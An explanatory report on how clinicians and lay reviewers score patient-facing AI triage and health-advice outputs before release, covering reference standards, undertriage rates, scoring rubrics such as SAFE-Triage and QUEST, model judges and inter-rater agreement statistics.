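# How human reviewers evaluate patient-facing clinical predictions before release

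## What is being checked before patients see a prediction?

A patient-facing clinical prediction is a statement software makes to a patient about their own health, such as how soon to seek care, what the illness might be, or what a test result means. Triage chatbots, symptom checkers and tools that explain laboratory reports all make these predictions, and the newer ones use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to write them. Before a tool is released to the public, clinicians or trained reviewers usually read and score a sample of what it writes. Each thing the tool tells a patient is called an output, and each person who scores outputs is called a reviewer, or in research papers sometimes a rater, annotator or evaluator.

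In late August 2025, a man in his early sixties with high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease felt discomfort in his chest and neck, pain in his lower molars and a cold sweat. He blamed his teeth or tiredness, and his home readings, a pulse of about 100 and a systolic blood pressure of about 110, did not alarm him. He then typed "chest and neck discomfort, toothache, cold sweat" into a commercial chatbot. He was having a heart attack, and according to the case report, *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction*, the chatbot's answer led him to seek emergency care.

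Suppose he had also typed in his readings, and the chatbot had replied that this was probably a dental problem, that his pulse and blood pressure were reassuring, and that he should see a dentist this week and get help if things progressed. A reviewer would mark the urgency as wrong, because chest discomfort with a cold sweat needs an emergency department now. A reviewer would also look for questions the chatbot failed to ask. The man had not mentioned his high blood pressure, and the chatbot did not ask about his history. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) lists this fault as missing history-taking. In one of its examples, a parent writes that their child passed out during a sporting event, and the chatbot answers without asking about the heart.

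The phrase "if things progress" is unclear wording because it leaves the man to guess what to watch for and where to go. The remark about his pulse and blood pressure is false reassurance. *Generative AI in consumer health* (Tilton, Caplan and Cole, 2025) describes how medically plausible language can leave out warning signs or fail to convey urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example from a test of the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In an asthma case that physicians had classed as an emergency, the tool flagged a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing ventilation, but then discounted it, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

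### What counts as a prediction

An urgency level is the most obvious prediction, but other outputs also commit the tool to something that it cannot yet know.

| Output | What the tool predicts |
|---|---|
| Urgency level | How soon this patient needs care, and so what waiting would risk |
| Possible diagnoses | What an examination and tests would find |
| Explanation of a result | What the finding means for this patient, for instance that a slightly high value is harmless |
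| Drafted reply to a patient's message | What a competent clinician would answer, plus any forecast in the text, such as a rash fading within a week |
| Renewal decision | Whether another supply of the same medicine will be safe without a new appointment |

One tool can produce several of these at once. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a symptom assistant from the health technology company Verily. The assistant recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. Unless it recommends immediate care, it also lists five possible conditions, gives self-care advice, explains when to escalate and suggests tests.

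Physicians' agreement with a tool's list of possible conditions can depend on whether they see it before giving their own view. When physicians wrote their own lists without seeing the tool's, the two lists shared at least one entry 76% of the time. When they saw the tool's list and judged whether it held at least one appropriate condition, the majority said yes in 376 of 377 cases. Part of the gap arises because the team matched the free-text lists by similarity of spelling, which can miss synonyms. But it is also easier to agree with a plausible list than to come up with it, and Patwardhan and colleagues treat the 376 of 377 result only as supportive evidence.

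Drafted replies may go through a person before they reach the patient. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians compared health workers' replies written with and without help from a GPT model, and rated the assisted replies as safer. The clinicians were rating the combined work of the health worker and the model, so their ratings would not apply to a tool that sends the model's text straight to patients.

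### Before release, before sending, after release

People can review a tool's outputs at three points. Before release, reviewers score a sample of outputs that no patient will act on, to estimate how well the tool would do on future cases. Once the tool is in use, a clinician can read every output and approve, correct or block it before the patient sees it. Or the tool can answer patients directly, and reviewers can read a sample afterwards to catch faults that earlier testing missed.

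This report is mainly about scoring before release, but it also covers the other two because they are related. In a staged release, a tool can start with a clinician approving every prediction and move to sampled review as it meets set thresholds. Each correction a clinician makes during this process is also a kind of score.

They also matter because a score applies only to the version tested. Patwardhan and colleagues locked their assistant's configuration before testing, so their results apply only to that configuration. Draelos and colleagues could not do this with the public chatbots they tested. The model behind Meta's web address changed while they were collecting answers, so 15 of its 222 answers came from one version of Llama and 207 from the next. A hospital that buys access to someone else's model could face the same problem after release.

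### Cases, correct answers and scores

Before release there may be no patients to learn from, so the usual test input is a vignette, a written patient case. Reviewers also need a reference standard, the answer they will treat as correct. In the Verily study, Patwardhan and colleagues generated 800 synthetic cases from published telephone-triage protocols and kept 772 after removing duplicates and patients under 18. A simulated patient answered the assistant's questions in each case. Five physicians per case then read the vignette, the medical history and the conversation, but not the assistant's advice, and each chose a level of care. The level with the most votes became the reference standard, and ties went to the more urgent level.

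The comparison yields two kinds of error. Undertriage is advice to seek less urgent care than the patient needs, and overtriage is advice to seek more urgent care than needed. The assistant undertriaged 28 of the 406 urgent cases (6.9%), above the 5% limit the team had set in advance. It also sent 56 of the 305 non-urgent cases to self-care (18.4%), above the limit of 15%. It overtriaged 40 of the 364 cases where that was possible (11.0%), within the limit of 30%. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this difference and given both errors equal weight, although undertriage can delay life-saving treatment and overtriage mostly wastes time and money.

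Other teams take their reference standard from hospital records. Many emergency departments sort arrivals with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent, and the level a nurse recorded can serve as the correct answer. That level is an imperfect standard for a chatbot. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a triage scorecard, points out that the nurse could see the patient and their vital signs, while the tools being tested could not.

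A reference standard of this kind can't settle whether an explanation was clear, so reviewers use a rubric, a written form that lists what they score and defines each score. Many rubrics use a Likert scale, an ordered scale with a fixed number of points. The Verily reviewers rated advice from 1 (strongly disagree that it was appropriate) to 5 (strongly agree), and the averages ranged from 3.99 for suggested tests to 4.41 for advice on when to escalate. Draelos and colleagues had physicians label each answer acceptable or problematic, then tag the problems. The tags were unsafe, problematic content, missing important information, missing history-taking, and poor writing. Poor writing included an overlong answer with the critical fact at the end, where a patient might never reach it. Physicians called between 21.6% and 43.2% of answers problematic, depending on the chatbot. Those rates are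 out of date because the chatbots were from late 2024, but the tags are still useful.

### Why exam accuracy does not replace review

Language models do well on medical licensing exams, but people still have reason to read their answers one by one, partly because patients ask different kinds of questions. Draelos and colleagues compare a typical exam question with a typical patient's question. The exam question describes a 46-year-old woman with double vision, gives her pulse, blood pressure and full examination findings, and offers a fixed set of answers, one of which is right. The patient asks, "How do I get rid of my headache?" Most of the work in answering the patient is taking the history that the exam question already provides.

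The answer format also matters. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies, based on 64 responses to just four vignettes (two illnesses, each with and without test results). Their prompt required the tool to pick one of four lettered urgency levels. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that requirement on other models, because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. On their own asthma case, three of five models each chose the emergency letter in at most 6 of 25 runs. The same three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when they could answer in prose.

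The effect reversed on the original study's four emergency vignettes, where six models undertriaged 17% of the time with the exam-style prompt and 50% of the time in free text. All the free-text errors were advice to be seen the same day, which the scoring placed in the "within 24–48 hours" category. Many free-text answers also made going to hospital depend on something the patient was to check or report. Someone with clinical training has to judge whether "be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your inhaler stops helping" is safe advice for a particular patient, because an answer key doesn't cover it. One physician reviewed a small sample of free-text answers, weighted towards difficult ones, and rated 20 of 23 as clinically safe.

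Overall accuracy also depends on which cases are in the test. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models averaged 89% on 50 vignettes, but half of the vignettes were emergencies, so a tool that sent every patient to hospital would have scored 50%. Error rates can also be higher than average in high-risk cases, where mistakes matter most. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions, Grok 4.1 undertriaged 13.3% of all cases and 22% of the high-risk ones. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% and 8%, respectively.

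### What reviewers usually do

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) gives the broadest recent picture of current practice. It is a scoping review, a survey that maps how a field works without grading each study's quality. The researchers found 4,347 records, screened the 2,525 that remained after removing duplicates, and included 71 studies in which people judged a language model's health answers. Of these, 45 concerned information for patients and the public, and 26 concerned clinical work. The studies used many different names for what they scored, which the researchers grouped into six indicators. The counts below come from their lists of studies, and one study can appear in several rows.

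| Indicator | What it asks of an output | Studies (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Is it factually right and in line with guidelines? | 56 |
| Relevance | Does it answer this question, for this person, in a usable way? | 38 |
| Completeness | Does it cover what the question requires? | 37 |
| Clarity | Can the intended reader follow it? | 27 |
| Safety | Could it cause harm or confusion, and does it warn where it should? | 18 |
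| Consistency | Does it hold together, and does the same question get the same answer again? | 13 |

Surprisingly, only about a quarter of the studies scored safety separately, and only one checked whether the answer gave appropriate warnings. A reviewer who had only an accuracy scale could still mark down the dentist advice to the man with chest pain, but the form would not record that the error might have killed him.

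Of the 68 studies with enough detail to classify, 47 had panels of five reviewers or fewer, including 22 with only one or two. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Nine studies combined clinicians with other people, such as patients, students or researchers, and all nine examined information for the public. For scoring, 24 studies used a five-point Likert scale, 23 used a rubric that the researchers had written themselves, and only two used a validated instrument alone.

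Results are hard to compare when research teams write their own rubrics. Yang and colleagues found "usefulness" in several studies and had to classify it as relevance, completeness or clarity, depending on what each team meant by it. Five studies did not define their indicators. Classifying indicators is also partly subjective. For example, Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024) reviewed 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* and arrived at 17 dimensions, including empathy and bias.

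The 2026 review by Yang and colleagues could easily have missed developers' own pre-release testing, because it excluded 105 reports on choosing or tuning a model and another 33 on technical development. The remaining studies mostly show how researchers grade general chatbots that the public can already use (70 of the 71 tested some version of ChatGPT). Although the review was published in August 2026, it covers papers only up to the end of July 2025.

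*Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used safety as its primary outcome. Five clinical reviewers scored 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease without knowing which chatbot had written them. In *Clinical Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Bilgiç and Karacan, 2026), three chatbots answered 25 questions about haemorrhoids, and two surgeons judged the answers by consensus.

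## What do reviewers score, and who are the reviewers?

In November 2026, Heerschap and colleagues published an unusually detailed scorecard for triage tools that talk to patients, and tried it on two tools with three groups of reviewers. The scorecard is the human part of SAFE-Triage, a method from a team based mainly at Duke University. The method also includes automated measures of the text, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person, and simulated cases of rare or dangerous illness. The team published the whole form, its instructions to reviewers and most of the scores, so readers can work out what a high score means and what it can miss.

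### The scorecard and the two tools

Reviewers score each output from 1 to 6 on 13 dimensions. Three concern clinical performance, six concern the conversation with the patient, and four concern a summary that the tool writes for the clinician who will see the patient next. The summary should follow SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), a common format for handing over a patient.

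The prompted tool is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with written instructions, and it chooses the questions, the likely diagnoses and the urgency level. In the rule-augmented tool, a statistical model sets the ESI level from the case record, and the patient's answers don't affect it. The statistical model also supplies a sequence of yes/no questions, while a language model words the questions, suggests diagnoses and writes the summary.

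Both tools worked through the same 40 vignettes, which the team built from emergency department records in MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised hospital data. The cases covered nine common complaints, such as abdominal pain, chest pain and dizziness, and all five ESI levels. The team cut off each history where emergency staff began their assessment, so the tools received only what a patient could have reported from home. A language model played the patient and used the record to answer questions.

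Two critical care clinicians practised on five cases and then independently scored all 40 for both tools. They were told to score from the tool's output and the conversation before opening the full patient file. If their scores were one or two points apart, the team averaged them. If the scores were three or more points apart, adjudication replaced both with an agreed score. This happened for 21 of the 1,040 pairs of clinician ratings (2.0%), 19 of them for the rule-augmented tool. The table gives the final averages.

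| Group | Dimension | What the reviewer judges | Prompted tool | Rule-augmented tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance | Diagnosis accuracy | Whether the tool found the likely conditions | 5.29 | 4.44 |
| | Question sufficiency | Whether it asked enough to be safe | 5.18 | 4.08 |
| | Triage advice | Whether the level of care fits the case | 5.35 | 4.25 |
| Conversation | Medical jargon | Whether the terms suit the patient | 5.83 | 5.00 |
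| | Clarity | How easy the text is to understand | 5.98 | 4.96 |
| | Fluency | How smoothly it reads | 5.88 | 4.60 |
| | Coherence | Whether the replies fit together | 5.76 | 4.31 |
| | Relevance | Whether the questions fit the complaint | 5.91 | 4.28 |
| | User trust | Whether a patient would trust and follow it | 5.94 | 4.61 |
| Clinician summary | Completeness | Whether the key facts are there | 5.93 | 4.75 |
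| | SBAR adherence | Whether it follows the format | 5.94 | 5.00 |
| | Prudence | Whether it admits uncertainty | 5.91 | 4.85 |
| | Brevity | Whether it is concise without losing meaning | 5.91 | 5.04 |

The prompted tool scored highest for clarity and lowest for question sufficiency, diagnosis and triage advice. The rule-augmented tool also scored lowest for question sufficiency and triage advice, although its scores for relevance and coherence were nearly as low. Both tools were weak on parts of the form that matter most for safety. This is partly hidden in an overall average, because only three of the 13 dimensions are clinical. The prompted tool averaged 5.75 overall, but 5.27 on the clinical dimensions and 5.90 on the other ten.

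The form defines each score in words. For triage advice, a 6 means that the level of care is fully appropriate, and a 5 allows mild overtriage or undertriage that is unlikely to cause harm. A 1 means dangerously wrong advice, such as reassuring someone who needs emergency care. Most scores can reflect either undertriage or overtriage. A 2, for example, covers advice that could delay proper care and advice that could lead to far too much of it. Readers can therefore tell from the rule-augmented tool's average of 4.25 that its advice was often somewhat off, but not whether it tended to recommend too much care or too little.

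### High scores beside undertriaged emergencies

Heerschap and colleagues ran a separate test to measure the direction of errors. They had both tools assign ESI levels to 10,030 emergency visits and compared these with the levels that triage nurses had recorded. The prompted tool chose a less urgent level than the nurse for 13.1% of patients, and the rule-augmented tool did so for 29.8%. These errors were more common among the sickest patients. Of the 1,185 people whom nurses had placed at ESI 1, the prompted tool gave a less urgent level to 67.1%, and the rule-augmented tool did so for 85.1%.

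The tool's score of 5.35 out of 6 for triage advice isn't directly comparable with its undertriage of two thirds of the most urgent patients, partly because the nurses had vital signs and the tools did not. If a man types that he feels weak, a nurse who has just found that his blood pressure is dangerously low could put him at level 1, while someone who has only his message could put him at level 2 or 3. The clinicians who scored the vignettes didn't have vital signs either, so they could reasonably approve advice that a nurse at the bedside would have considered too slow.

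The cases and the task also differed. Only five of the 40 vignettes were at ESI 1, too few to lower the average much. The vignettes left out injuries and most sudden neurological problems, and in the large test the prompted tool undertriaged 26.3% of patients with acute neurological complaints. Each tool in the large test produced a level directly from the case information, without a conversation, whereas the clinicians scored a recommendation in words after an exchange with a simulated patient.

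The size of the errors also matters. Nearly all of the prompted tool's errors at ESI 1 were by a single level, and only 1.9% of these patients were placed two or more levels too low. In one vignette, a woman in her twenties had fever, headache and a stiff neck, and the nurse had placed her at ESI 1. The prompted tool named meningitis and assigned ESI 2 in all 20 repeated runs. Each run counts as undertriage, yet a clinician could reasonably give the same output a 5. The rule-augmented tool made larger errors, placing 45.1% of ESI 1 patients at level 3 or lower.

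The nurses' levels are also debatable. In a follow-up analysis of hospital records, about half of the ESI 1 patients (581 of 1,184) survived without ever needing intensive care. Heerschap and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the nurses were wrong, since quick treatment may be the reason those patients did well. But it does mean that 67.1% is not the share of dying patients whom the tool would have sent home. The ranking of the two tools is more reliable than either tool's error rate, because the rule-augmented tool did worse even though the team had fitted its statistical model to the same 10,030 visits, which should have made its results look better.

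The instruction to score the conversation before reading the file keeps reviewers from blaming a tool for facts it could not have known, but it also hides failures in how the tool collects facts. Another vignette describes a man in his sixties with worsening back pain, whose record mentioned leg weakness and loss of bowel control, which are warning signs of pressure on the spinal nerves. The nurse had placed him at ESI 1. The rule-augmented tool asked about numbness, leg weakness or bowel function in all 20 runs, but the simulated patient never answered yes. The tool concluded he had low back pain and assigned ESI 3. A reviewer who reads such a conversation without the file sees sensible questions, reassuring answers and advice that fits them.

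### Clinicians, emergency physicians and students

Critical care clinicians treat people who are already in hospital, while emergency department staff normally do triage. To see whether specialty mattered, the team asked two emergency physicians, who could see the earlier scores, to score the same 40 cases. The team also recruited two postgraduate students with little medical knowledge to score only the six conversation dimensions. Each cell in the table gives the prompted tool's average, followed by the rule-augmented tool's.

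| Dimension | Critical care clinicians | Emergency physicians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical jargon | 5.83 / 5.00 | 5.47 / 5.29 | 5.58 / 4.30 |
| Clarity | 5.98 / 4.96 | 5.75 / 5.33 | 5.70 / 5.30 |
| Fluency | 5.88 / 4.60 | 5.60 / 5.00 | 5.24 / 5.15 |
| Coherence | 5.76 / 4.31 | 5.56 / 4.78 | 5.50 / 4.95 |
| Relevance | 5.91 / 4.28 | 5.50 / 4.36 | 5.72 / 5.35 |
| User trust | 5.94 / 4.61 | 5.33 / 3.88 | 5.24 / 3.67 |

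All three groups preferred the prompted tool on every dimension they scored. The emergency physicians were stricter about trust and prudence. Their trust averages were close to the students', and they gave the prompted tool 5.12 for prudence, compared with 5.91 from the critical care clinicians. With only two people in each group, specialty can't be separated from personal strictness, so these scores don't show that emergency physicians are better at spotting overconfident triage. One of the two emergency physicians gave the prompted tool an average of 5.09 and the other 5.74, a difference almost twice as large as the one between the specialties. The emergency physicians had also seen the earlier scores, which may have kept their own scores closer to them.

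The students' scores barely correlated with the critical care clinicians'. The Spearman correlation was 0.133 for the prompted tool and −0.121 for the rule-augmented tool, where 1 means the two groups ranked the outputs in the same order, 0 means their rankings were unrelated and −1 means one ranking reversed the other. A ceiling effect partly explains the result for the prompted tool, because the clinicians gave it so many 6s that there was little difference left to rank. The rule-augmented tool's scores varied more, but the correlation was no better.

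The students gave the rule-augmented tool 4.30 for jargon and the clinicians gave it 5.00, probably because clinicians no longer notice which words are technical. The students scored it much higher for relevance (5.35 against 4.28), perhaps because judging whether a question is relevant takes medical knowledge. If so, lay reviewers are useful for assessing jargon and clarity, but their relevance scores are weak evidence of whether the tool asked the right questions.

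The students are also a poor stand-in for patients. Heerschap and colleagues describe them as young, healthy and free of chronic conditions, whereas the median age in the vignettes was 55.5. The students were also reading someone else's conversation at leisure, without pain or fear. Other studies have used similar stand-ins. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 30 volunteers from a Stanford research registry rated their satisfaction with replies to messages that other people had sent to their doctors. They preferred the AI's replies to the clinicians' (3.96 against 3.05 out of 5), perhaps partly because the clinicians' replies were much shorter, averaging 254 characters against 1,471. The volunteers were most satisfied with the AI's answers about cardiology, while clinicians rated its answers about endocrinology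 highest.

A more serious weakness of lay reviewers is that they often can't tell when an answer is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants were willing to act on low-accuracy AI answers, which they rated about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of type 2 diabetes, suggests another reason for generous ratings. Physicians compared AI with adequate clinical care, while patients compared it with having no information at all, a standard that an unsafe answer can still meet.

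In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to the same 30 questions from a medical forum, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. The physicians rated ChatGPT-5 clearly above Claude 4.1 Opus for accuracy (4.03 against 3.65 out of 5), but the lay people trusted the two almost equally (3.98 and 3.91). The lay people did notice some differences. They ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings when judging whether answers gave clear steps to take, but in the opposite order when judging ease of understanding. Their average age was about 25, so they were no more representative of typical patients than the two students in the SAFE-Triage study.

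### Reviewers who knew which tool they were scoring

Unlike the reviewers in that study, the critical care clinicians in the SAFE-Triage study knew which tool had produced each output, so their expectations could have influenced their scores. After scoring a case, they also rewrote the output of only the rule-augmented tool into the version they would have preferred, and spending hours correcting its text could easily lower a reviewer's opinion of it. All six human reviewers are also authors of the paper, which is common in small studies but gives them a stake in the result.

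Scores of about 5.9 on nearly every non-clinical dimension could reflect a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Brevity may be an example, because the clinicians scored the prompted tool higher for it even though its outputs were nearly twice as long on average (230 words against 125). But a halo isn't the only possible explanation, since the form defines brevity as being concise without losing meaning, and both language models that later scored the outputs also scored the prompted tool higher for it.

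Hiding the tools' identities would have been difficult here, because reviewers could recognize the rule-augmented tool from a conversation made up of yes/no questions. Many studies don't face that difficulty, yet of the 142 studies that Tam and colleagues reviewed, only 41 reported that reviewers were unaware of the source of the answers, and 80 didn't report whether reviewers knew.

### The same form in the hands of a language model

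Heerschap and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 score each output seven times on the same form, leaving out user trust, and used the median. GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than the clinicians but also rated the prompted tool higher, by 4.54 to 4.24 in the main results. A later comparison lists different GPT-5.2 averages, 4.15 and 3.64, alongside 4.51 and 3.71 from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompted tool scored higher with both models. Claude's scores are a useful check because the prompted tool is itself GPT-5.2, and a model from another company should be less likely to favour its writing.

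The model judge was much less successful at telling good outputs from bad ones within a tool. Its average correlation with the clinicians across the dimensions was 0.19 for each tool. This overstates their agreement because the team averaged the absolute values of the correlations, so a dimension on which the judge tended to reverse the clinicians' ranking counted as agreement. With the signs kept, the averages fall to about 0.10 for the prompted tool and 0.12 for the rule-augmented tool. On jargon, GPT-5.2 gave the prompted tool 3.00 and the rule-augmented tool 5.47, while the students preferred the prompted tool by 5.58 to 4.30.

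The judge did better when it was also given the clinicians' rewrites of the rule-augmented tool's outputs. Its correlation with the clinicians on triage advice rose from 0.31 to 0.73. The same two clinicians produced both the rewrites and the scores used to test the judge, so the improvement may partly reflect access to their opinions. Simple text formulas did worse than the judge, and a standard readability score had essentially no correlation with the clinicians' scores for clarity (−0.006). Other studies of model judges (covered in a later section) use different tasks and reach more varied results.

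### What "helpful" means on different forms

The SAFE-Triage form has no item for helpfulness, although that is probably the first thing most people would want to know about a health chatbot. Researchers who do score helpfulness can mean quite different things by it.

One meaning of helpfulness is usefulness to the patient. Tam and colleagues file helpfulness under "usefulness", which they define as practical value for the person's own problem, including whether the person can act on the answer. The lay reviewers in the study by Afolabi and colleagues scored a similar quality, called actionability. Their instructions contrasted "Call your doctor today" with "This might be many things". By that standard, the invented reply telling the man with chest pain to see a dentist this week is quite helpful because it gives him a clear step to take, even though following it could kill him.

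Other forms come closer to measuring trust. Tam and colleagues use "trust" to mean confidence that a model will give accurate, fair and safe answers. Afolabi and colleagues asked lay people only whether an answer sounded reliable and believable, and a confident wrong answer can easily sound that way. On the SAFE-Triage form, the top score for trust means that the reviewer would follow the advice, which is good only if the advice is right. Warmth can also mislead. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, reports that higher ratings for empathy sometimes went with more potential for harm and less agreement with scientific consensus.

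When a clinician will read a draft before it is sent, helpfulness often means how much work the draft saves. One hospital study in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* measured this by how many of the AI's drafts staff used, which was an average of 20%. *The potential utility of CHATGPT4.0 as an AI assistant*, a study of an oesophageal condition, asked reviewers how comfortable they would be sending each answer to a patient. An answer about treatment options scored 3.67 for accuracy and 4.00 for completeness, but only 3.00 for comfort.

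The most practical version is a four-point editing scale from *Research through Evaluation (RtE) for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, which tested a bot that drafts replies to patients having radiotherapy for prostate cancer. The choices are:

- use the reply without editing
- minor editing, taking less than a minute
- major editing
- would not use the reply

The editing scale can reveal problems that the other scores miss. A patient wrote that he had been told not to take tamsulosin, a drug for urinary symptoms, because of his cataract surgery, and asked whether he would still benefit from it. The human care team's reply told him how to wean himself off the drug, which he had apparently already stopped taking. Reviewers gave the reply 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, 5.0 for clarity, 4.5 for empathy and 3.0 for completeness. On the editing scale they marked it "Would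 not use this", and they preferred the bot's reply.

However, when a tool answers patients directly and nobody is there to edit the answer, only the first choice on the editing scale is a pass. Editing time measures the clinician's effort, and a dangerous mistake can take seconds to fix. For example, changing "see a dentist this week" to "call an ambulance now" would count as minor editing.

### How an average can hide a dangerous answer

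The same problem arises when a team reduces many scores to one number. Suppose two tools each answer ten patients, and reviewers score the triage advice from 1 to 6.

| Tool | Scores on ten outputs | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.5 | 1 |

Half of Tool A's outputs are slightly imperfect. Tool B produces perfect advice for nine patients and advice to stay at home for a tenth who is having an emergency. Their average scores are identical, and with more outputs, the one bad answer would barely change the average. If 39 outputs averaged 5.5 and one scored 1, the overall average would be 5.39, slightly above the 5.35 that the prompted tool received for triage advice. An average of 5.35 therefore can't rule out such an answer, though it doesn't show that the prompted tool gave one.

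Averaging across dimensions can also hide low scores within a single output. The dentist reply might get 1 for diagnosis, 2 for question sufficiency and 1 for triage advice, then 5 on each of the other ten dimensions because it is readable, polite and well organised. Its average would be 4.2 out of 6.

Averaging reviewers' scores can also leave one reviewer's serious warning unexamined. Under the SAFE-Triage rules, if one clinician gives the triage advice a 2, meaning that it could delay proper care, and the other gives it a 4, the final score is 3. Nobody has to discuss the disagreement, because the rule for adjudication depends on the size of the gap between the scores.

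In a study by Draelos and colleagues, physicians gave four chatbots average scores between 3.38 and 4.02 out of 5, yet labelled at least a fifth of each chatbot's answers problematic. Reporting the lowest scores, or how many outputs scored 1 or 2, would make such answers visible. Some release rules go further and let one dangerous output block a tool, as a later section describes.

### QUEST, an earlier attempt at a standard form

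In 2024, Tam and colleagues proposed a standard framework, QUEST, to make scores from different studies easier to compare. It groups the 17 dimensions from their review under five principles.

| Principle | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Quality of information | Accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement, usefulness |
| Understanding and reasoning | Understanding, reasoning |
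| Expression style and persona | Clarity, empathy |
| Safety and harm | Bias, harm, self-awareness, fabrication or plagiarism |
| Trust and confidence | Trust, satisfaction |

QUEST also sets out a procedure in which a team first decides what the tool is for and which dimensions matter, then trains its reviewers and tries the form on a small batch. The reviewers discuss their disagreements, revise the guidelines and repeat the trial until they agree well enough for the team to calculate final scores. For decision support in clinical care, QUEST recommends at least 130 outputs and six reviewers. The figure of 130 comes from the upper range of sample sizes in earlier studies, so it reflects past practice more than a calculation of how many outputs are enough. The SAFE-Triage study used 40 cases and two clinicians, well below both numbers.

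QUEST has separate lines for harm, bias, fabrication and empathy. The SAFE-Triage form has no separate line for any of them, though it includes harm under other dimensions, such as triage advice. But QUEST has no line for whether the tool asked enough questions. Most of the studies behind it put general questions to a chatbot, with no particular patient in mind, so there was little history to take. The omission is serious for a triage tool, because question sufficiency was the weakest dimension for both tools in the SAFE-Triage study. The SAFE-Triage form also describes each score from 1 to 6 in words, whereas teams using QUEST write their own descriptions.

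QUEST has not become the standard. Many teams still write their own rubrics, and Heerschap and colleagues adapted SAFE-Triage from a different framework, SCRIBE, without citing QUEST.

In QUEST, Tam and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency department testing a triage tool for its staff. Triage experts first assess the same 130 cases as the tool without seeing its answers. A separate panel of three physicians and three nurses then compares the tool's advice with the experts'. If experts had triaged the SAFE-Triage cases in the same way, using only what a patient could report at home, the team could have checked how many of the apparent undertriage errors were real.

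## How is disagreement between reviewers measured?

The first thing to check is how widely the scores for each output vary, because an average can hide one reviewer's warning. Suppose four reviewers use the SAFE-Triage form to score the triage advice in two outputs. All four give the first output a 4. Two give the second a 6, and two give it a 2. Both outputs average 4, but the team can simply fix or accept the first, while someone needs to reread the second before it is released to a patient.

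The quickest way to find outputs like the second is to calculate each output's range, the highest score minus the lowest. The range is 0 for the first output and 4 for the second. The SAFE-Triage rule for adjudication relies on the range. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, is 0 for the first output and about 2.3 for the second. It uses every score, so it is more informative than the range when a panel is large.

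A count of how often reviewers gave each score is also useful. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, recommend a table of these counts, along with the median or most common score, because the step from 1 to 2 on an ordered scale may not be the same size as the step from 5 to 6.

Each reviewer's average score shows how strictly they rate. If a hospital required an average of 5.5, the prompted tool in the SAFE-Triage study would fail on one emergency physician's scores (5.09) and pass on the other's (5.74).

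### Exact and within-one agreement

Exact agreement is the number of outputs to which two reviewers gave the same score, divided by the number of outputs they both scored. Within-one agreement also counts scores that are one point apart. If Reviewer A gives three outputs a 3, a 4 and a 5, and Reviewer B gives them a 4, a 5 and a 6, exact agreement is 0% and within-one agreement is 100%.

The correlation between these two reviewers is still a perfect 1, which is why Geijer and colleagues advise against using correlation to measure agreement. If the team withholds any output that scores below 4, it would withhold one output based on Reviewer A's scores and none based on Reviewer B's.

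Within-one agreement is easy to achieve on a short scale. Two people who pick numbers from 1 to 5 at random will be within a point of each other 52% of the time. If every score is a 4 or a 5, within-one agreement is 100%. Exact agreement is also inflated when most outputs deserve the same score, and statisticians have developed several corrections for this.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two reviewers mark 100 outputs as safe or unsafe.

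| | Reviewer B: safe | Reviewer B: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: safe | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 93 of 100 outputs, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.93. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for chance agreement, compares this with the agreement expected if each reviewer had marked the same number of outputs "unsafe" but picked them at random. Reviewer A marks 95% of outputs safe and Reviewer B marks 96% safe, so by chance they would agree on "safe" for 0.95 × 0.96 = 0.912 of the outputs and on "unsafe" for 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. Expected agreement (Pe) is the sum, 0.914.

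κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In this example, agreement could have exceeded chance by up to 8.6 percentage points, but it did so by only 1.6.

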